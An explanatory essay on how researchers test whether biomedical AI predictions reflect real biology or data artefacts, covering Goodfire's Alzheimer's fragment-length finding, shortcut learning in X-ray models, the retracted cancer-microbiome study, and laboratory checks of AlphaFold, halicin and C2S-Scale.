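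### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a search for a signal that would be much more useful. Goodfire sells tools for working out what neural networks have learned. It examined Pleiades, a network built by the company Prima Mente, to find out how the network detected Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood.

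When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the bloodstream as short fragments. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA sequence, but cells also attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to it, which help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags, known as methylation, differs between a brain cell and an immune cell, so a fragment's tags give a clue to which type of cell it came from.

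A fragment's length also carries information. DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins. About 147 base pairs, the paired letters of the DNA code, wrap around each cluster, and a short stretch of DNA links it to the next. Enzymes tend to cut these exposed links, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs long, the length of the DNA around one cluster plus its link. A change in how cells package their DNA, or in how they die, can change the mix of fragment lengths.

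*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, a 2025 preprint, introduced the network in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion weights. Pleiades was trained much like a language model, by predicting the next item in a sequence of 1.9 trillion items, each a letter of DNA or a methyl tag. This first stage of training required no information about who was ill.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier that combined the network's output for each fragment into a summary of each region of the genome, then combined those summaries into one prediction per person. It trained the classifier on 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. Patients and healthy participants were similar in age and sex. The team set aside 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, for the final test.

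### Taking the network's activations apart

Goodfire first checked which properties of a fragment it could recover from Pleiades's activations, as McGrath and colleagues had done with chess concepts in AlphaZero. Methylation and length were both easy to recover. But a network can represent a property without using it for a particular prediction, so these results could not show what the Alzheimer's classifier depended on.

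The company then used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few features. In its basic form, it does two calculations:

f = TopK(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here x is the list of activations for one fragment. W and b turn it into a list of candidate features, and TopK keeps the few largest and sets the others to zero. The result, f, shows which features are present and how strongly. D and c then rebuild the activations from those features as x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Goodfire used a variant that picks the largest features across a whole batch of fragments, so that complicated fragments can use more features than simple ones.

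Limiting the autoencoder to a few features at a time makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose a network has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, which represent the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It could rebuild the activations (3, 3) from three units each of the first two features, or from three units of the third alone. If it may use only one feature, it has to use the third. When two activations regularly rise together because of one underlying property, such as a fragment's length, this limit pushes the autoencoder to represent that property as a single feature.

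Goodfire next estimated how much a small change in each feature would alter the Alzheimer's prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The company had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

To find out whether fragment length was useful without the network, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier. The company calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept only the measures that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. The classifier was a weighted sum of the eleven that remained. For comparison, Goodfire used the same procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which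 cells the fragments came from.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 outside people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### How much the result can bear

Twenty-five people is a very small sample. If 12 had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, there would be 156 pairs to rank, and moving one patient from the top of the list to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.08. That is more than the difference between length alone (0.78) and everything combined (0.84). The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely. Length probably does better than guessing in this group, but the claim that it generalises better than methylation could easily be wrong. With 200 people, half of them ill, an AUROC of 0.78 would have an interval of about 0.72 to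 0.84. Goodfire said validation in larger groups was under way.

A bigger sample would not settle whether the signal comes from the disease. Goodfire itself warns that its methods reveal what drives a prediction, but not whether that is biology or an artefact of data collection. Sample handling is an obvious possible cause. If a tube of blood stands for hours before a laboratory processes it, white blood cells can burst and release long pieces of fresh DNA. A study that drew patients' blood at a clinic and volunteers' blood somewhere else could therefore find a difference in fragment length unrelated to Alzheimer's.

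As a precaution against this, the company ranked each person's regions by fragment length instead of using the lengths themselves. If poor handling makes all of a person's fragments five base pairs longer, the ranking stays the same. But ranking cannot remove the effect of DNA from burst white blood cells, which would affect some regions more than others because different cells package different regions tightly.

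The outside group gives some protection, since a handling problem would have to run in the same direction in both studies to produce a false success. Goodfire also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51. The company takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result does count against a general effect of being ill, but a handling artefact would also disappear if the Parkinson's study had treated patients' and volunteers' blood alike. A more direct check would be to split each person's blood sample, process the parts after different delays, and see whether the 11 measures change.

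The idea was also less new than the title suggests. Goodfire acknowledges that cancer researchers had been using fragment lengths to detect tumours since at least 2019, and it drew on their work when choosing its measures. A scientist who knew that research could have tried using fragment lengths to detect Alzheimer's without a 7-billion-weight network. According to Goodfire, nobody had done so systematically, and the network's contribution was to move fragment length up a very long list of things to test. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the method that produced the suggestion.

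If the signal is real, it will be an unusually clear example of something new but learnable, because the finding can be reduced to 11 measurements that any suitably equipped laboratory could make and use without Pleiades. For now, it supports only the weakest sense of "beyond human conception". Experts had not expected length to matter in Alzheimer's, but they already had the concept and were using it for another disease, much as chemists already had halicin in their catalogues.

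Patients would benefit only if the new measurements added something to existing tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the US regulator cleared its first blood test for the disease in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026. The first measures two proteins to assess whether a person has amyloid plaques, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's. Doctors previously needed a brain scan or a spinal tap to confirm the plaques. The Pleiades preprint says that the network performed best when combined with protein markers. A larger study could give everyone the protein test and then check whether fragment lengths improve the diagnosis.

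## Audits that traced predictions to artefacts

If Goodfire's fragment-length signal came from how laboratories handled blood, it would be a shortcut that no one had noticed. Researchers have traced models' predictions to similar shortcuts in several better-known cases.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute chest X-rays from 1,000 patients. The first treats the sickest people in its region, and 300 of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 30 at the second. A model learns only to recognise the hospital from the lettering in the corner of the image. It gives everyone at the first hospital a high score and everyone at the second a low one.

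Pairing each of the 330 sick people with each of the 1,670 others makes 551,100 pairs. In 291,000 of them, the sick person comes from the first hospital and the other from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. In 21,000 it ranks them the wrong way round. The remaining 239,100 pairs come from a single hospital and are ties, which count as half:

AUROC = (291,000 + 119,550) / 551,100 ≈ 0.745

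Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Held-back patients from the same two hospitals would give the same pooled result. That result could be mistaken for a discovery, because radiologists don't use the lettering to diagnose pneumonia.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana.

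A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both. But ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's, so much of its pooled score came from telling the two hospitals apart.

In Indiana, the network scored 0.815, slightly better than it did within either of the places where it had trained, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that it failed at a new hospital. It had learned something about lungs, but less than the pooled score of 0.931 suggested. The Indiana data included only 39 cases, so the score there could be off by about 0.07 in either direction.

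The researchers then varied the shortcut deliberately. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two training sources and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both sources had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The stronger shortcut probably made the network worse at detecting pneumonia from the lungs themselves, though 39 cases are too few to be sure.

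A separate network, trained only to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

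The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images.

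*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* describes a similar result for 17,587 X-rays. Networks could predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the patient. They identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, cites this work as showing that the scanner predicts fractures perfectly, which is a much stronger claim than that networks can identify the scanner perfectly.

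### COVID-19 models trained on two collections

If every case comes from one source and every healthy person from another, a model that only recognises the source has an AUROC of 1. Many early models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays learned from such data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they relied on. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The team audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

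The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH that predated the disease. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, so its X-rays with and without COVID-19 should have been more alike. Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-back images from the same dataset and badly on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second.

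DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the networks had learned real signs of COVID-19 that looked different in Spain. Many people who test positive have normal-looking lungs, for example, while published images tend to show obvious disease. But the performance gap remained when the team counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Using simpler networks didn't close the gap either.

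To identify the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps and then edited images to test what the maps highlighted. In one experiment, they swapped the letters marking the patient's left or right side between a COVID-positive X-ray and a negative one. This raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative image and cut them about 280-fold for the positive one. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none lowered the odds as much for the positive image, and only four raised them as much for the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold.

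The networks had probably learned some real signs of disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the lettering. However, they concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

Some of the performance that carried over to the other dataset may also have come from shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, and could tell whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients from the front because they cannot stand, so this clue to illness can work at almost any hospital. Zech and colleagues give the further example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which show clearly on an X-ray. A model that detects the tube could pass tests at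 many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to look for particular shortcuts in COVID-19 collections. Differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three had supplied the positive cases for DeGrave's Spanish dataset. The findings are compatible with DeGrave's, because DeGrave's negative cases came from a different collection and a detector for sharpness would not detect lettering.

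### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a shortcut can look like a discovery. They trained standard networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a person avoided refried beans or beer, and the networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as writing that the networks were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

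The predictions weren't due to chance, however. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks used differences in equipment and between clinics, and could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. In a related study, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between the clinical centres, so recognising the centre could help to predict an outcome. Eating habits also differ between cities, and between men and women. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the team blocked one shortcut, the network would "instead learn another it previously ignored".

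The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose images Pierson's team also used to predict knee pain. An AUROC of about 0.7 on these images is therefore weak evidence that a network has found anything in the knee. The pain result has better support because it held up after adjusting for recruitment site and when tested at new sites. Training the same network to predict beer drinking and testing it at a new site would still have shown how well a network can predict there without a medical signal.

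### Microbes that were not in the tumours

One serious mistake of this kind began with *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020), which searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of genetic data from tumours, for traces of bacteria and viruses. Sequencing machines produce millions of short stretches of DNA or RNA, called reads. Nearly all reads from a tumour are human, so the team looked among the rest.

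The study reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mixture of microbes. Most of its models were 95–100% accurate at telling one cancer from the others. Microbial DNA in blood plasma also distinguished 100 cancer patients' samples from those of 69 healthy people, which suggested a new blood test. To guard against contamination, the team's strictest filter discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data. The study helped launch a company, Micronoma, and other papers cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

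Some of the microbes made no sense as signs of cancer. For example, the most important one for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and found two errors.

The first problem was that the analysis counted human reads as bacterial. Poore and colleagues had treated a read as non-human if earlier software had failed to match it to the human genome, but that software misses many human reads. Samples from the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues checked still contained an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads each. Poore and colleagues then compared the reads with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Many of those microbial genomes were unfinished drafts containing bits of human DNA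 labelled as bacterial, so human reads matched them.

In bladder cancer, the original study reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the re-analysis found 36. To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues compared one tumour's reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, which gave 1,434,287 matches. About 98% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of matches to 10,792.

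The second error arose in normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between the laboratories that sequenced the samples. Before normalisation, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from Hepandensovirus, and it had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use that value to identify most of the adrenal tumours.

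To measure the effect, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 types of microbe for which every original count was zero. A table of zeros contains no information that could distinguish one cancer from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. The resulting models identified a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly excluded 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancers, these models performed at least as well as the published ones.

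Normalisation can make zeros informative about tumour type even if the calculation doesn't use the diagnosis. A common conversion adds 0.5 to a count, divides by the sample's total reads in millions, and takes the base-2 logarithm. A zero then becomes −1 in a sample with 1 million reads and −3 in a sample with 4 million. If one type of tumour tends to have more reads, its zeros will form a recognisable group. Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the original normalisation went wrong, but suspected that information about the cancers had leaked into it.

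### The authors' reply and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the result in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They said that the normalisation did not use cancer type. When they divided the data by sequencing centre, the unnormalised counts separated the cancers about equally well within each centre. They estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their databases contained human sequences. They still found differences between cancers when they repeated the work with cleaned databases and with their critics' method.

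The comparison within centres is good evidence against the charge that normalisation created the whole signal, but it does little to answer the charge that human reads were miscounted as bacterial, because those reads were already in the original counts. Tumours gain and lose pieces of their chromosomes in patterns that vary between cancers, so miscounted human DNA could help to identify a cancer without any bacteria. A contamination rate of 1% is not reassuring either, because the usual contaminants are sequences that occur in many copies in human DNA. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that tens of thousands of human reads can match a single such sequence in a bacterial genome.

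Another of the reply's results may count against its conclusion. With newer corrections, the team's models used tumour DNA to distinguish 24 cancers with a balanced accuracy of 76.9%, and tumour RNA to distinguish 32 cancers with 79.2%. But laboratories had collected the RNA by selecting for a long tail that human messenger RNA has and bacterial messenger RNA lacks. Ge and colleagues argue that any bacteria in such data are almost certainly contaminants. If so, the models performed at least as well on RNA data that should have contained almost no trace of tumour bacteria.

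*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024, after expert reviewers considered the criticism and the reply. The notice said that some conclusions were "no longer supported", and all the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the work, still maintained that its main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them in *Retraction Note* when they could not reproduce their results after re-analysing their data with updated methods.

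Ge and colleagues extended the re-analysis to 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. Half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. Their method could still detect expected microbes. It found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, the known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours and one of 66 non-tumour samples. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* reports that the work was later published in *Science Translational Medicine*.

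George Austin and Tal Korem, who co-wrote the 2024 reply, later argued that normalisation can legitimately give mostly empty measurements values linked to a disease. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) did not object to the theory but challenged them to replicate one of their examples, a link between kidney cancer and a bacterium known only from a Siberian soda lake. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that these errors matter most in tumours and blood, which contain little microbial material, and much less in stool, which contains plenty.

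### Race predicted from medical images

Not every surprising signal is an error in the data. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays and other scans, including scans from hospitals they had not trained on. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* calls the accuracy "astonishing" and notes that nobody had known this was possible.

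Researchers still dispute what the networks detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar test on echocardiograms, ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at another institution, but predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly. The researchers concluded that their networks inferred race from known confounders. They note that heart measurements change with age and differ between the sexes but hardly vary with race. This doesn't settle the question for X-rays, which show bone, fat and other tissue that an echocardiogram doesn't.

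The signal could also come from how staff acquire images. If patients of one race more often go to a hospital with older machines, a network could learn race from the machine, though that clue should usually fail at other hospitals. But if those patients more often arrive through emergency departments that use portable scanners, the type of machine could predict race across a whole country. Good results at outside hospitals therefore make a local quirk unlikely, but they don't show that the signal is anatomical. Researchers could test whether image acquisition explains the predictions by comparing patients imaged on the same machine with the same settings, or by altering an image's contrast and framing to see whether the predicted race changes.

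A network that uses this signal can cause harm, whatever the signal's source. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors miss half of the cases in one group. The training labels will show rates of 10% and 5%. A network that can recognise the group may learn to give its members lower scores for identical-looking lungs. Those lower scores would count as more accurate in tests that use the same doctors' labels, and a radiologist who cannot see race in an X-ray would have no easy way to notice the problem.

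### Checks that separate signals from artefacts

Researchers have five main ways to test whether a prediction depends on the disease.

| Check | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside patients | Test the model at hospitals that supplied no training data | Shortcuts that work everywhere, such as a patient's sex or a chest tube |
| Matched controls | Compare sick and healthy people of the same age and sex, from the same hospital and machine | Differences that nobody recorded or thought to match |
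| Negative-control outcomes | Train the same model to predict something the data should not reveal | Shortcuts linked to the disease but not to the control outcome |
| Removing the suspected feature | Hide, swap or edit the feature and see whether the prediction changes | Other traces of the same information |
| Simple baselines | Measure how well the hospital, age or sex predicts the disease without the image | Confounders left out of the baseline |

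A negative control is useful only if it keeps the suspected error in place. When Sepich-Poore and colleagues scrambled the labels on their samples, accuracy fell, as it should for a real signal. But scrambling also breaks any link between a cancer and a laboratory error, so accuracy would have fallen even if the predictions had come from an artefact. Gihawi and colleagues' table of zeros was more informative because it removed the microbes and kept everything else.

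Tests that hide part of an image can also mislead. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), researchers masked different regions of medical images. On chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions. On photographs of the eye, networks trained to detect glaucoma showed no such sign, but the researchers warn that a network can use the right region for the wrong reason. For example, the area around the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, also differs between the sexes.

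Matching also has a drawback. If a disease really is more common in older people, matching by age removes a true and useful predictor along with the shortcut. The matched score measures only whether the image adds anything to what the doctor already knows about the patient, which is the right test for a claim to have discovered a new sign.

### Shortcuts in large pre-trained models

These checks are becoming harder to apply because developers increasingly build many medical tools on one large pre-trained model. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each tool predicts from those numbers. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the embedding can pass to many later tasks. Two tools for different diseases could then share a fault, just as several Go programs misjudge large rings of stones.

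The paper offers software that audits the embeddings before anyone builds a tool on them. Such an audit can reveal that an embedding contains information about the scanner model or the patient's race, but it cannot by itself show that a later tool uses that information, as Goodfire found with methylation.

*RoentMod* (2026) takes the other approach, using a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to look for shortcuts in other models and correct them. If an edit that adds only an enlarged heart changes a model's pneumonia score, for instance, the model is confusing the two conditions. The edits also need checking, because an editing model learns from hospital data too. The one that DeGrave and colleagues trained changed the lettering along with the lungs.

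## Laboratory tests of model predictions

An audit re-examines existing data. When a model predicts how a molecule or a cell will behave, researchers can also test the prediction in a new experiment, much as AlphaGo could play out an odd move. The experiment avoids many confounders because the researchers decide which cells receive the treatment.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 protein shapes were known, compared with billions of sequences. Their program predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and,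 where available, the measured shapes of a few relatives.

Biologists had for years used the related sequences as a clue to a protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one is positively charged and the other negatively. A mutation that makes both positive would push them apart, and the protein might work badly until a second mutation restored the attraction. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together over millions of years. Biologists call this co-variation, and they can measure it without knowing the shape.

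Take 100 related proteins and two positions, each positive in half of the proteins and negative in the other half. If the positions are unrelated, about 50 of the proteins should have opposite charges there. If 90 do, the positions may well touch. One measure of the link is mutual information:

M = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

p(a, b) is the share of proteins with charge a at the first position and charge b at the second, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each position alone. The sum covers all four combinations of charges. M is 0 if the positions are unrelated and would be 1 if the charges were always opposite. In this example it is about 0.53.

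With few sequences, chance produces too many false links. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions. If every pair were like the one above but its two positions varied independently, nearly 500 pairs would have opposite charges in at least nine out of 10 sequences by chance. With 30 sequences, the expected number of pairs reaching 90% falls below one.

Co-variation also spreads through chains of contacts. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C will vary together even if they are far apart. With the figures above, A and C would have the same charge in about 82% of proteins.

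AlphaFold keeps one table for the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and 48 network blocks pass information between the two tables. Part of each block combines positions three at a time, because the distances between any three points must form a triangle. A final stage places every amino acid in space, and the program then feeds its result back in and repeats the process.

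Jumper and colleagues trained the network on measured structures, then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on both sets. This resembles self-play, but no game result showed which predictions were right, so the new network could learn high-confidence mistakes. The extra training still improved accuracy considerably.

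Biologists already had a good way to test such programs. In the CASP contests, which began in 1994, teams predict protein shapes while laboratories are still measuring them, and independent assessors score the predictions, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains. Teams therefore can't train on the answers or pick a flattering test. An earlier version of AlphaFold led one category in 2018 with a score of 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. In 2020 the redesigned program had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

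The program's median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close relative among its training structures, so it was not simply copying known shapes.

No person could make AlphaFold's predictions, but they rest partly on a signal people had already found. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits them to decades of laboratory measurements and earlier statistical methods as well as the new network. Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond about 100. They suspect that the network needs these sequences to find the protein's rough shape but relies on them much less to refine it.

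If AlphaFold has learned something about folding that biologists don't know, the way it refines a predicted shape is a likely place to look. The team trained extra modules to draw the predicted shape after each block of the network. For one difficult coronavirus protein, the network rearranged the shape through many blocks before settling. These drawings show when the network reaches its answer, but they don't contain a rule that biologists could learn.

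Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions without such a rule because they can check the important ones. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. Across 10,795 protein chains, these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy, which makes them a useful but imperfect warning of errors. Daniela Rhodes, who spent her career measuring the structures of biological molecules, says in People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) that an AlphaFold result is "still a prediction".

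### Halicin and later antibiotics

Barzilay's team, with Jonathan Stokes as lead author, published its work on halicin in 2020. The researchers first tested 2,335 molecules and found that about 5% stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network to predict this effect from a molecule's structure, then used the network to rank molecules it had not trained on.

Halicin came from a collection of about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. The team tested 99 of the compounds the network ranked highest in this collection, and 51 of them (about 52%) stopped the bacteria from growing, roughly ten times the rate in the training set. Some of the 51 were probably chemically related to familiar antibiotics, which would make their activity easier to predict.

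The team separately applied the network to more than 107 million molecules from the ZINC15 database. The team tested 23 of them, and eight worked. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* notes that all eight were structurally unlike known antibiotics and that two worked against a broad range of bacteria. A success rate of about one in three is impressive for unfamiliar molecules. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, a 2026 paper, explains that older models often failed on such molecules.

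Many accounts merge the two searches. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, for example, gives the impression that halicin came from the 107 million ZINC15 molecules. Kohli calls halicin the kind of discovery that is "inaccessible or prohibitively difficult using traditional methods". That is true of the ZINC15 molecules, since no laboratory could test 107 million. But a team that had already tested 2,335 molecules could have tested 6,000 more, so ordinary screening could have found halicin.

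Chemists often compare two molecules by listing the small structural features of each and dividing the number they share by the total number found in either. Two molecules with 10 features each, four of them shared, score 4/16, or 0.25. Halicin's similarity to the antibiotic metronidazole is only about 0.21 by this measure, but *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that both molecules, like the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, have a nitro group attached to a five-membered ring.

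The researchers also helped to make the result look unconventional. The network predicted which molecules would work, and the researchers chose which of the highly ranked ones to test partly for their structure, favouring those that did not resemble existing antibiotics.

The neural network identified halicin as a likely antibiotic, which experts had not expected, but its prediction did not show how the drug works. Researchers found through experiments that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their cell membrane, which few antibiotics do. The network had no direct information about acidity because it had trained only on molecular structures and on whether bacteria grew.

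Halicin also treated infections in mice, but there seems to have been no trial in patients, and the main evidence for it still comes from bacteria and mice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a review from February 2026, describes antibiotics found with AI as "clinically and biologically confirmed", but "clinically" overstates the evidence for halicin.

Later programs have gone from choosing molecules to designing them. In 2025 a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported making 24 molecules designed with the help of AI. Seven killed bacteria, and two reduced infections in mice, one of drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other of the hospital infection MRSA. Many compounds that cure mice later prove toxic or ineffective in people, so these results are an early stage of drug development.

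### A drug that works only with interferon

Testing a molecule on bacteria gives a simple result. Cell2Sentence-Scale (C2S-Scale), a language model from Google and Yale University, made a more complicated prediction about human cells. The model reads a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active.

Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, where immune cells can inspect them. This is called antigen presentation, and many tumours escape attack because they do too little of it. Interferon, a signalling protein, can increase it. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes a search for a drug that would boost antigen presentation only where a little interferon was already present.

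The team simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs both in patient samples with immune activity and low levels of interferon and in isolated cells. Between 10% and 30% of the drugs the model picked out already had support in the literature. Silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, was among those that did not. The model predicted that it would have a strong effect in the patient samples and little or none in the isolated cells.

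The researchers then tested the drug on human neuroendocrine cells, a type missing from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they increased antigen presentation by roughly 50%.

The test is well designed because the separate treatments serve as controls, and they show that interferon alone didn't produce the whole increase. The result confirms that the combination worked in those cells. It doesn't show that immune cells then killed a tumour, or that the combination would help a patient.

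The prediction was new in a limited sense. People chose the goal, knew that interferon mattered, and already suspected that CK2 influenced the immune system. But according to Azizi and Perozzi, nobody had reported that silmitasertib enhanced antigen presentation. The model connected familiar ideas, and biologists could understand the connection immediately.

One success also provides little evidence of the model's general accuracy. Azizi and Perozzi report that several experiments confirmed the silmitasertib result, but not how many other predictions the team tested. If 40 of 4,000 drugs would work, a team testing 20 at random would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of them. A single hit in 20 tests would therefore be weak evidence for the model, much weaker than a hit on the first test.

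### When simple formulas do as well

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) ran a broader test of cell models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used experiments in which scientists had perturbed genes (made them more or less active) and measured how the activity of other genes changed.

The researchers tested five large models pre-trained on single-cell data, along with two other deep-learning models. C2S-Scale was not among them. In one task, the models trained on the effects of changing 100 genes one at a time and 62 pairs of genes together, then had to predict the effects of changing 62 other pairs.

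The main competitor was simple addition:

predicted result = result for gene A + result for gene B − result for untreated cells

Suppose a third gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after a change to gene A and 6 after a change to gene B. Adding the two increases, 2 and 1, to the original 5 predicts 8 after both changes. This formula used no data on paired changes, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger average error.

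Adding up the effects of individual changes cannot predict surprises, such as two changes that cancel out or reinforce each other. Deep models that had learned something subtle about cells should have done better here. The researchers found 5,035 surprising effects among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

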